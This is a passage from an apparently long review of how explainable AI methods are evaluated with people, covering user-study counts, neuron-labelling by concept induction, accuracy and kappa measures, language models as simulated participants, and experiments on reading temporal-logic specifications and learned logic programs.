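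Other reviews show that Suh and colleagues' search missed many papers. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers that include user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found 97 such papers in nine conference series over five years. If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, the share with user studies would be 3.3%, but this isn't an estimate of the true share because the two teams searched differently. Suh and colleagues accept that their criteria could be far off, and point out that ten times as many human studies would raise the share only to 7%.

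The 18,254 papers also include many that nobody would expect to run tests with readers. A paper counts as explainable AI if "XAI" appears in its abstract, even if it just uses an existing tool to see which weather variables drive a crop forecast. Suh and colleagues say a later search could separate types of research.

Of the 237 relevant papers, 109 (46%) mentioned people in this way but didn't test their method on anyone. Some authors claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others had trained their method on data from people or compared its output with human annotations.

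The conference figures are more relevant here, since more of those papers propose explanation methods. But Moshkovitz and colleagues relied on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of the 617 papers claims. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few answers checked across so many questions, the accuracy of the user-study answers remains uncertain. The share of papers with user studies was at least consistent, between 9% and 11% at each of six conferences. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claim to test faithfulness and 4% use simulated users.

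Suh and colleagues cite Nauta and colleagues' figure from an earlier review, which also found that one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few chosen examples. Together, the conference counts suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at major AI conferences involve human testing. The review by Stan and colleagues offers no evidence that symbolic methods do better.

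### The quality of the studies that exist

Many of the studies that involve people can't show whether readers understand the explanations. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 don't give the number of participants and three give only an approximate number. Many tested tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts on students, and several had only two or three domain experts. Authors often didn't report their connection to the participants, which matters because colleagues have reasons to judge the work favorably.

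The questions were often weak too. Some studies only asked participants whether they found the output explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. A method can win that comparison even if people learn nothing from it about how the model behaves.

Pičulin and colleagues report similar faults in their larger set. Most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, or a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the system. Without one, a researcher who finds that people trust a network more after reading its rules can't tell whether any official-looking text would have had the same effect. Most studies also use participants and tasks that differ considerably from those in real use.

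Authors then tend to generalize too far beyond their samples. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) distinguishes between restricted conclusions, such as "participants preferred" a kind of explanation, and unrestricted ones, such as "people prefer" it. Only the restricted conclusion describes what the researchers observed. The unrestricted one requires a sample that represents people in general, or at least the intended users, and computer science students rarely represent either group.

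### Concept induction, from neurons to people

*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* provides unusually detailed evidence. In it, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) aim to give individual neurons labels that people can understand without knowing much about deep learning. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and bedrooms, and examined the 64 neurons in a layer near its output.

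Their method, *concept induction*, is a search for a description that separates two groups of examples. For each neuron, the positive group P contains the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative group N those that activate it to at most 20%. The images come with lists of the objects they show, which a program links to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. Given this background knowledge, the ideal description E is true of every image in P and of none in N. When there is no perfect description, the program ranks the candidates by their coverage:

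coverage(E) = (images in P that fit E + images in N that don't fit E) / (all images in P and N)

For neuron 1, the best description was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Dalal and colleagues tested this hypothesis on new pictures from a Google image search. Of 186 crosswalk pictures, 88.7% activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of pictures found with other labels. They then repeated the comparison with 47 held-back crosswalk pictures, 43 of which activated the neuron.

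Testing labels on new pictures is much better practice than reporting coverage alone. Fifty of the 64 neurons responded to at least one image, and all 50 got a label with a coverage of 0.96 or more. Only 20 of those labels passed the test on new pictures, which required at least 80% of the pictures found with the label to activate the neuron. The label for neuron 60, "paper_towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures activated the neuron. Some failures may be due to the search results, since most of the crosswalk pictures that didn't activate neuron 1 were computer-generated. But coverage would be a poor guide in any case, because it also counts the negative images that a description correctly excludes. If 10 images are positive and 990 are negative, a description that fits no image at all has a coverage of 0.99.

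A confirmed label can still mislead, because the 80% requirement doesn't measure how often the neuron responds to other things. Neuron 43 is labeled "central_reservation", the strip that divides a highway. It was activated by 97.5% of the held-back pictures of central reservations, but also by 85.4% of the other pictures. The label also passed the statistical test, because the neuron responded more strongly to central reservations. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed that test. In a collection with few highways, a reader who took activation of neuron 43 as a sign of a central reservation would be wrong most of the time.

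Dalal and colleagues report what they call error margins, the share of pictures without the labelled object that activate the neuron beyond a threshold. For "buffet", the margin is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the neuron's maximum. They infer that when the neuron passes this threshold, it has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This doesn't follow, because the margin doesn't account for how rare buffets are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron passes the threshold for all of them. It also passes the threshold for 12.4% of the other 9,900, which is about 1,230 pictures. Roughly 92% of its detections would then be false.

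They also checked the margins on 1,050 images from their original collection, after paying crowd workers to fill in missing object labels. At the 20% threshold, the share of false responses was lower than the margin for 28 of 33 concepts. Buffet was one of the five exceptions, with 25.8%.

Besides these annotators, Dalal and colleagues recruited 300 people to compare explanations and analysed the answers of 265. Each participant saw two sets of eight photographs from different kinds of scene, along with two lists of seven concepts, and chose the list that more accurately described the difference between the sets. The lists came from people, concept induction, or GPT-4, which had received the same object labels. Participants preferred the human lists to those from concept induction 83% of the time, and to GPT-4's 69% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's lists to those from concept induction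 63% of the time.

This experiment carefully tests whether a list of words fits a set of photographs. The participants didn't predict anything about the scene network or its neurons, so the experiment doesn't measure whether labels like "cross_walk" help anyone understand that network. To the extent that the results bear on readability, they favour the language model over the symbolic method, as Dalal and colleagues report.

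Their main argument for concept induction is that people can inspect its reasoning but not GPT-4's. That helps someone who wants to know why neuron 1 got its label, but it doesn't make the label more accurate or useful. They also prefer concept induction because its confirmed labels are more varied. GPT-4's labels passed the statistical test for 25 neurons and concept induction's for 19, but many of GPT-4's were broad and repeated, such as "Bathroom" and "Street Scene". A broad label might be enough for someone who wants to know which room a neuron is associated with, but useless to someone looking for the object that caused a mistake. Neither the number of labels nor their variety can settle which set is better, and finding out would require giving people a task to do with the labels.

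### Better user studies or better foundations?

Pičulin and colleagues think the main remedy is better research with people. They believe the purpose of explainable AI is to meet society's needs, and that a score computed without users can't show whether an explanation does so. They want higher standards for user studies, more recognition for good ones, and less reliance on computed scores. The faults they list suggest they would be satisfied by a study that others can repeat, that includes a baseline and a placebo, that states its limits honestly, and that uses participants and tasks close to the real ones.

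Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field's main fault is that it developed its methods before deciding what they were for, and that it has been unable to accumulate results since. By their count, 77% of papers propose a new method and 11% formally define their goal. Without a definition, they argue, nobody can say which properties an explanation needs, which test would reveal their absence, or what a user is supposed to do with the result. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, but they want researchers to give these questions priority.

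They would accept a paper's claim if the paper met five conditions. It must define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, describe a concrete use, and test the explanation in that use, either with people or with a computed measure already validated for the task. They specify that tests with people should measure whether performance on a task improves, not whether users find the explanation plausible or satisfying. The two papers therefore largely agree on the design of the final experiment but disagree about the obstacles to running it.

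Other authors have combined the two positions. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, call user studies indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative and usable. But they say that researchers adopted these studies too quickly, often reusing questionable designs, and produced findings that are difficult to compare. *Position: XAI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* gives a reason to start with the mathematics, reviewing results that show popular methods attribute importance to features statistically independent of the prediction target. A user study can't fix such a method, although it might reveal that people draw the wrong conclusions from it.

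Wagner and Garcez's truth value of 0.98 illustrates the case for foundations. An experimenter who didn't know how they computed it wouldn't know what users should conclude from it. If users saw the number and misjudged the network, the experimenter couldn't tell whether they had misread the number or it was misleading. The game-board proofs illustrate the opposite case, because their lists of pixels come with a guarantee but would be of little use to most people.

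Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that explainability might succeed without theory, as deep learning did. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its improving accuracy, while explainability has none. This is a good reply, but it strengthens the argument for user studies. People's performance on a well-chosen task is the most obvious candidate for the missing signal, and researchers could start measuring it before they agree on a definition of explanation.

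Whether a neurosymbolic explanation is ready to be tested with readers depends on what it claims. Some claims already have the foundations that Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for. "The leading digits 0 and 1 guarantee that the first number isn't greater" is precise, refutable and faithful to the symbolic program, but it still needs a test with readers. A truth value isn't ready for that test until researchers report how they computed it. Neuron labels are partly ready. Dalal and colleagues define and test what activates a neuron, but a reader also needs to know whether the network's output depends on that neuron.

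## How human understanding is measured

Measured understanding depends on the task a researcher chooses, because an explanation that helps with one task can be useless for another.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations of explanations into three levels:

- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A computed measure, such as the number of conditions in a rule, stands in for the quality of the explanation.
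- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task. They needn't be experts, so it's fairly cheap to recruit many of them.
- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests the intended users on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients.

Fidelity and truth values belong to the first level. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most appropriate when tests with people have already shown that the type of model is interpretable, but they also accept it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. For the third level, they recommend comparing the explanations with ones written by people. A formula might help a nurse more than no explanation, but less than two sentences from a colleague who knows the system.

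### Five tasks

The symptom checker from earlier adds 2 for fever and 1 for cough, and gives a positive result if the total is 2 or more. It can provide sample items for most of the common tasks.

| Task | Sample item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A patient has a cough but no fever. What will the checker output? | Negative, since the score is 1 |
| Predicting the effect of a change | A patient with fever and a cough got a positive result. What would the result be without the cough? | Still positive, since the score is 2 |
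| Finding a planted fault | Some copies of the checker output "fever" for every note from one ward. Is this one of them? | Depends on the copy |
| Judging a specification | A lift obeys the rule "while the door is open, the motor is off." Could the door open between floors? | Yes, if the lift has stopped there, so the rule doesn't make it safe |
| Deciding when to rely on the system | The checker says this patient is negative, and here is why. Is she ill? | Whatever is true of the patient |

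The second task, also called *counterfactual simulation*, has two versions. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask participants what they would change to get a different output, as does *Rules or Weights?* (2026). Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, show participants an altered input and ask for the output, which is easier to do at scale. In one of their items, a network has rated the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered review replaces "sucks" with "bothers" and changes a few other words. Participants have to say whether the rating changes, and the correct answer is that it stays positive.

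A test of fault-finding must include sound systems as well as faulty ones, because a participant who calls every system faulty will find every fault. A test of judging specifications must likewise include safe ones, because someone who rejects every specification will never approve an unsafe one. For both tests, researchers should report how often people detect real problems and how often they raise false alarms. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) includes a fault-finding task in which people used explanations to detect bugs in training data. They judged 15 test items without being told whether their answers were right.

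In the last task, the correct answer depends on the patient, not the checker. Researchers need separate scores for the cases the checker gets right and the cases it gets wrong, because an overall score can hide a habit of agreeing with the checker.

If the explanation is a surrogate, the researcher also has to decide what participants should predict. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes between matching the AI's output and matching the output of the simpler model that explains it. Suppose a loan officer correctly applies a surrogate rule to an applicant for whom the rule and the network give different outputs. She has understood the rule, but her prediction about the network is wrong. Reporting both scores would show whether poor predictions come from participants misapplying the surrogate or from the surrogate failing to match the network.

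### Gain, base rates and guessing

The basic measure of an explanation's effect is the *gain*:

gain = performance with the explanation − performance of a control group without it

If nurses with the rules correctly predict 85% of the checker's outputs and nurses without them correctly predict 78%, the gain is 7 percentage points. Both groups should see the same examples of the checker's behaviour, because people can learn a lot from examples alone.

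Even with a control group, raw accuracy can be misleading when one output is much more common than the other. Suppose a system says yes in 80 of 100 cases. A participant predicts yes in 90 of them and is right 82 times:

| | Participant predicts yes | Participant predicts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System says yes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| System says no | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This participant's accuracy of 82% is barely higher than the 80% someone could get by always predicting yes, knowing only that yes is the system's usual output. The participant recognised just 6 of the 20 cases in which the system's output was no.

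*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two sets of answers would have by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here the two would both say yes by chance in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both say no in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Always predicting yes would give a kappa of 0.

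Participants can also score well by ignoring the system and answering the question themselves. If a network classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, a person who judges every review correctly will match it 90% of the time. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because the person's answers do agree with the network's. Hase and Bansal prevented it by choosing test items so that true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives were equally common. A participant who always gave the true answer would then match the network half the time, as would one who always said "positive".

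Balancing makes the network's errors much more common in the test than in use, so the resulting accuracy doesn't estimate how well people would predict the network in practice. Researchers can get a rough estimate by calculating accuracy separately for each of the four kinds of item and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in use.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, participants see an input with its explanation and predict the output. Hase and Bansal object that many explanations reveal the output directly. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant who reads "probability of positive: 0.93" can answer "positive" without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and for testing.

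The forward test has four stages. Participants first study 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predict its outputs for new cases. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations, and predict the outputs for the same new cases again, without explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants can still see the explanation when they predict, but it is for the original input, not the altered one.

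Removing the explanation also makes the test depend on memory, which has little to do with understanding. Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned. A general list of rules doesn't state the answer to any particular case, so it could reasonably stay on the screen if users would have it at work. The test would then measure whether people can apply the rules.

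Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. But participants had also seen the examples and the test cases a second time, which might have helped by itself. A control group that repeated the procedure without explanations would have shown whether it did.

One study tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers about film reviews and a table of personal data used to predict income. Only LIME on the income data clearly improved accuracy across both kinds of test, by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. A method that explains outputs by comparing them with similar cases improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results among the 20 comparisons in the study's main tables, and chance alone would produce about one if no method worked. The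 wide intervals also mean some other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

### When ratings and performance disagree

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they perform with it, though ratings are much easier to collect than test results. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income data, a combination of four methods was among the highest rated but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal note that they haven't shown ratings and accuracy to be unrelated.

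*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant saw both types of explanation.

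In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's decision and explanation, then judged the meal themselves. Two smaller groups did the second task, one without explanations and one without the AI.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
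| Accuracy when the AI erred: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who judged the meals themselves preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors when the explanations showed similar meals. When the AI was right, their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two types. Choosing the explanation people preferred would therefore have made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

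The first experiment would have misled them too, because it found no difference in accuracy between the explanations and recorded the opposite preferences to the second. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the AI's explanations to predict its output, but can skip them when making a decision themselves. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, participants in the second experiment earned $5 instead of $2, so the task wasn't the only difference between the groups.

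Baselines also matter when interpreting the scores. In the first experiment, participants were told each meal's true fat content, so they could have matched the AI 75% of the time by assuming it was right, but they averaged 64%. In the second, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% when they also had explanations. Explanations added 6 percentage points, but the AI alone would have done about as well as the people it was helping.

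Asking participants to think aloud can also change the result. When 11 people thought aloud during the second task, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

#### Placebos and the feeling of understanding

Some of an explanation's effect may come simply from its presence. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz studied "placebic" information in exchanges between people in 1978. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues that applied the idea to trust in intelligent systems. For the symptom checker, a placebic explanation might read, "The checker gave this result because of the patient's data."

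Empty explanations don't always persuade people. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, with meaningful explanations, random ones or none. Neither kind of explanation raised reported trust in any classifier, and explanations lowered it for the most accurate one. The study also measured trust by how people changed their own labels after seeing the system's. On this behavioral measure, meaningful explanations produced the most trust in the 76% classifier and random ones the most mistrust.

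Explanations can also make people overconfident. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how things like zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar finding with AI by Chromik and colleagues. After seeing explanations of a model, users felt they understood its behaviour but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

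*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) tested Shapley explanations, which divide the credit for an output among the input features. People thought they could learn from these explanations how to get a different outcome, but the explanations don't include that information. For example, a rejected applicant who learns that income counted most against her still doesn't know what income would have been enough.

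#### What ratings are good for

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that explanations generally improve how well people think they understand a system, but have mixed effects on tested understanding. It classifies 22 of the 97 studies it reviewed as measuring perceived understanding and 25 as measuring tested understanding, but only nine as measuring both. Those nine are the most useful for finding out when people who think they understand a system actually do.

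Ratings remain the right measure of people's experience, such as whether they find a notation exhausting or an explanation confusing. Buçinca and colleagues add that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation, which matters because a formula can't help people who won't read it. But one kind of rating can't replace another. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which tested explanations of programs that reason from explicit beliefs and goals, people didn't consistently prefer the explanations that produced more trust.

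### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have given the tasks to language models instead. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare methods that explain text classifiers through concepts. One of the classifiers predicted people's professions from short biographies. A language model was given a description of the task and examples of the classifier's outputs with explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations.

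Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o mini for about $7, which is about what half an hour of one participant's time would cost at the rate Hase and Bansal offered. Three language models ranked the explanation methods similarly, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank them the same way.

They also noticed that when the model could see the names of the professions, explanations made no clear difference to its predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Their test items were balanced, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs.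 Participants can therefore still do well on a balanced test by making the same mistakes as the system.

The explanations had little effect on the simulators' scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist concept with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor". The simulators scored 71.2% with each.

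*ConSim* tried to solve this problem by replacing class names with labels like "Class_0". The 2026 paper shows that explanations can then score well by revealing what the labels stand for. An explanation that only links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. These experiments used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, so larger models may behave differently.

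#### Do they agree with people?

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a human study comparing two types of explanation. The task was to judge whether a driver was over the alcohol limit in one set of cases, and whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe in another. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers.

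Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, made a broader comparison, with 14 models and five human studies. They compared rankings, on the argument that a model can get the order of explanations right even if its scores are wrong. In symbols, let μ be the average human score for an explanation and ε the model's error in estimating it. The model is certain to rank explanations i and j correctly if

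|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

that is, if its two errors differ by less than the human scores do.

In one of the five studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three explanation dashboards to improve a classifier. For 12 of the 14 models, the model's ranking of the dashboards correlated positively with the human ranking. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three items have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with any given order. The 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five models. Across all five studies, Kenny and colleagues report a positive trend for every model, with the closest agreement from OpenAI and Qwen models. They present the method as a complement to user testing.

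Their condition also suggests that language models are risky substitutes for people in tests of logical notation. Suppose loan officers predict a network's decisions 70% of the time with an explanation in English and 60% with a first-order formula. A language model that reads logic well might score 85% with the English and 90% with the formula, which is 15 and 30 points above the officers' scores. These errors differ by 15 points, more than the 10-point gap between the officers' two scores, so a test with the model would favor the formula even though the officers do worse with it.

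Agreement on averages is also weak evidence that a simulation matches individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) treats matching the average answer, the spread of answers and a particular person's answers as separate achievements. A simulated group could reproduce the average score of 20 nurses without reproducing the errors of three who misread a rule every time. Simulations have also clearly failed on other tasks. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and concluded that bias and a lack of depth kept it from simulating their behaviour accurately.

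Before an experiment with people, language models can still save researchers time by finding ambiguous questions or explanations that give away the answer.

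## What experiments with people have found

Several research groups have tested whether people can use rules and formulas, mostly in experiments without a neural network. Participants read rules that described the system or task exactly, with accurately named symbols. These conditions favour symbolic explanations because they exclude errors from probes that misidentify concepts and surrogates that miss part of a network's behaviour. If people still misjudge the system, they must have trouble reading the rules or working out what follows from them.

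### Judging whether a formula keeps a robot safe

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic. In signal temporal logic (STL), G means "always" and F means "eventually", each within a stated interval. For example, G[0,30](x < 5) requires x to stay below 5 from step 0 to step 30. Engineers use such formulas to specify how a robot may move, and some algorithms learn them from recorded behaviour.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can understand these formulas. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, but none had tested the claim on anyone except the authors. One formula from this literature, which Siu and colleagues call a simple case, reads in English: either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or z doesn't stay below 1.69 and y falls below 10.54 at some time from 473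 to 491. A reader can understand each part and still have little idea which movements the formula allows.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, including volunteers from the general public and researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, a blue agent had to reach a flag and carry it home without being caught by the red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan the specification allows will win, no plan can satisfy the specification, or some of the plans it allows will lose. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

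Checking whether a specification guarantees a win is hard because a participant must know that it allows no losing plan. Suppose a specification says only that the agent must bring the flag home within 30 steps. A participant might imagine a direct route that wins and approve the specification. But it also allows a route that passes a red agent, so it doesn't guarantee a win and should be rejected.

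Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, and approving every specification would give 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants approved specifications much more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This bias is especially worrying in a safety check because it concentrates errors on the unsafe specifications.

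Participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence didn't help in finding the errors. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28), and scores varied widely among the familiar participants. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods often use specifications without checking them by hand. They suspect that auditors, who practise looking for ways to break rules, may have more relevant training.

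Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem either. Length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, also had no significant effect, though even the shortest specifications may have been hard enough to hide any benefit of brevity.

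#### Earlier tests of people trained in logic

Siu and colleagues describe two earlier lines of research on Z, a language for specifying software. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often used the shortcuts of everyday language instead of reasoning logically. When a specification mentioned real-world things, participants drew on what they knew about them. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course recognised Z's symbols 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

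*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. According to Siu and colleagues, participants translated formulas into English fairly well but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. This matters for symbolic querying because users have to write a formula before they can read the answer.

In another part of that study, participants saw one sequence of events and judged whether it satisfied a formula. They did better than people in the capture-the-flag experiment, probably in part because they knew the logic, had only two possible answers, and had to consider one sequence instead of every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found one case, involving sequences that did not satisfy the formula, in which correct answers didn't significantly outnumber incorrect ones.

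### Asking people to show their work

If people approve specifications because they stop looking once they find one winning plan, making them look for more might help. In a sequel also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with a similar game. The blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from the red agents. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications guaranteed a win. The specifications were longer than in the first experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols, but used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY.

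Two groups had to draw routes before they answered, while a control group answered without drawing any. To call a specification valid, the drawing groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied it, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one losing route that satisfied it. For one of the drawing groups, the software rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
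|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew routes, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |

The accuracies and times exclude the eight people who gave up. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time and made no significant difference to accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the feedback group and the control group, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −6 to 16 percentage points.

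Overall accuracy was 65%, up from 45% in the first experiment, but participants now had two possible answers instead of three. Their accuracy was 15 percentage points above chance, only slightly more than the roughly 12 points in the first experiment. The two experiments also differed in their specifications, instructions and exclusions.

Some participants misread the rules. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification, often because they miscounted the steps or ignored part of the formula. But when a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than participants who correctly rejected it. Those who approved it had read the rules well enough to produce examples, but then took a few winning routes as proof that all routes win.

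One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. A solver searches for a counterexample in the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases and show them to people, but they didn't test this.

In the follow-up experiment, unlike the first, neither familiarity with formal methods nor the validity of the specification significantly predicted whether an answer was right. Only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5, so this was a weak test of the effect of expertise. The bias towards calling specifications valid may have shrunk because that answer required three routes and calling them invalid required only one, although the control group had no such incentive.

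### Whether a learned program can teach people

People do much better when they only have to apply a rule to one case. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, studied rules from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logic programs instead of neural networks. Such a program consists of facts and rules. For example, it might contain these lines:

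p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).

p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).

p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The first line means that A is a p of C if A is a p1 of some B and B is a p1 of C. The other two lines show that p1 means "parent", so p means "grandparent". If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p(john,harry) is true.

They define the *comprehensibility* of a program for a group of people as the average accuracy with which they can use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. This makes comprehension a score on a test, much like a school reading test. Their second definition concerns teaching. In 1988 Donald Michie had proposed calling a learning system *ultra-strong* if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than people who had only studied the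 same examples. If E is the set of examples and M(E) is the program that the machine learned from them, the system meets this standard for a group of people S when

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

where C is the average accuracy on new cases. The difference between the two sides is the gain from the explanation.

The test used a made-up chemistry problem with the same structure as the grandparent rule, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about families. All 43 participants were cognitive science students with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. One group of 22 first saw only examples and tried to work out the rule. Only one student succeeded and was excluded from the analysis. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly. After they saw the machine's rules, their average on a second set of questions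 rose to 5.24.

Some of this rise could have come from practice. The other group, also of 21 students, is a fairer comparison because these students saw the rules before answering any questions about the chemistry problem. They averaged 4.33, 2.57 more than the first group scored without the rules. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 1.2 to 4.0 questions, so the benefit was large despite the small study.

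The low starting score probably makes the rules look more effective than they were. The test followed the format of an earlier one, in which five of the seven questions asked whether a relation was true. Guessing on those five alone would give 2.5 correct answers on average, so the starting average of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions unanswered or said they didn't know. The rules may have made students more willing to answer, as well as improving their understanding.

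The rules were also correct by design, and students were asked what followed from them, so a student who applied the rules accurately got full marks. This is a fair test of whether people can read a logic program. It doesn't show what would happen if the rules imitated a neural network imperfectly, or compare Prolog with a clear explanation in English.

#### Names and invented concepts

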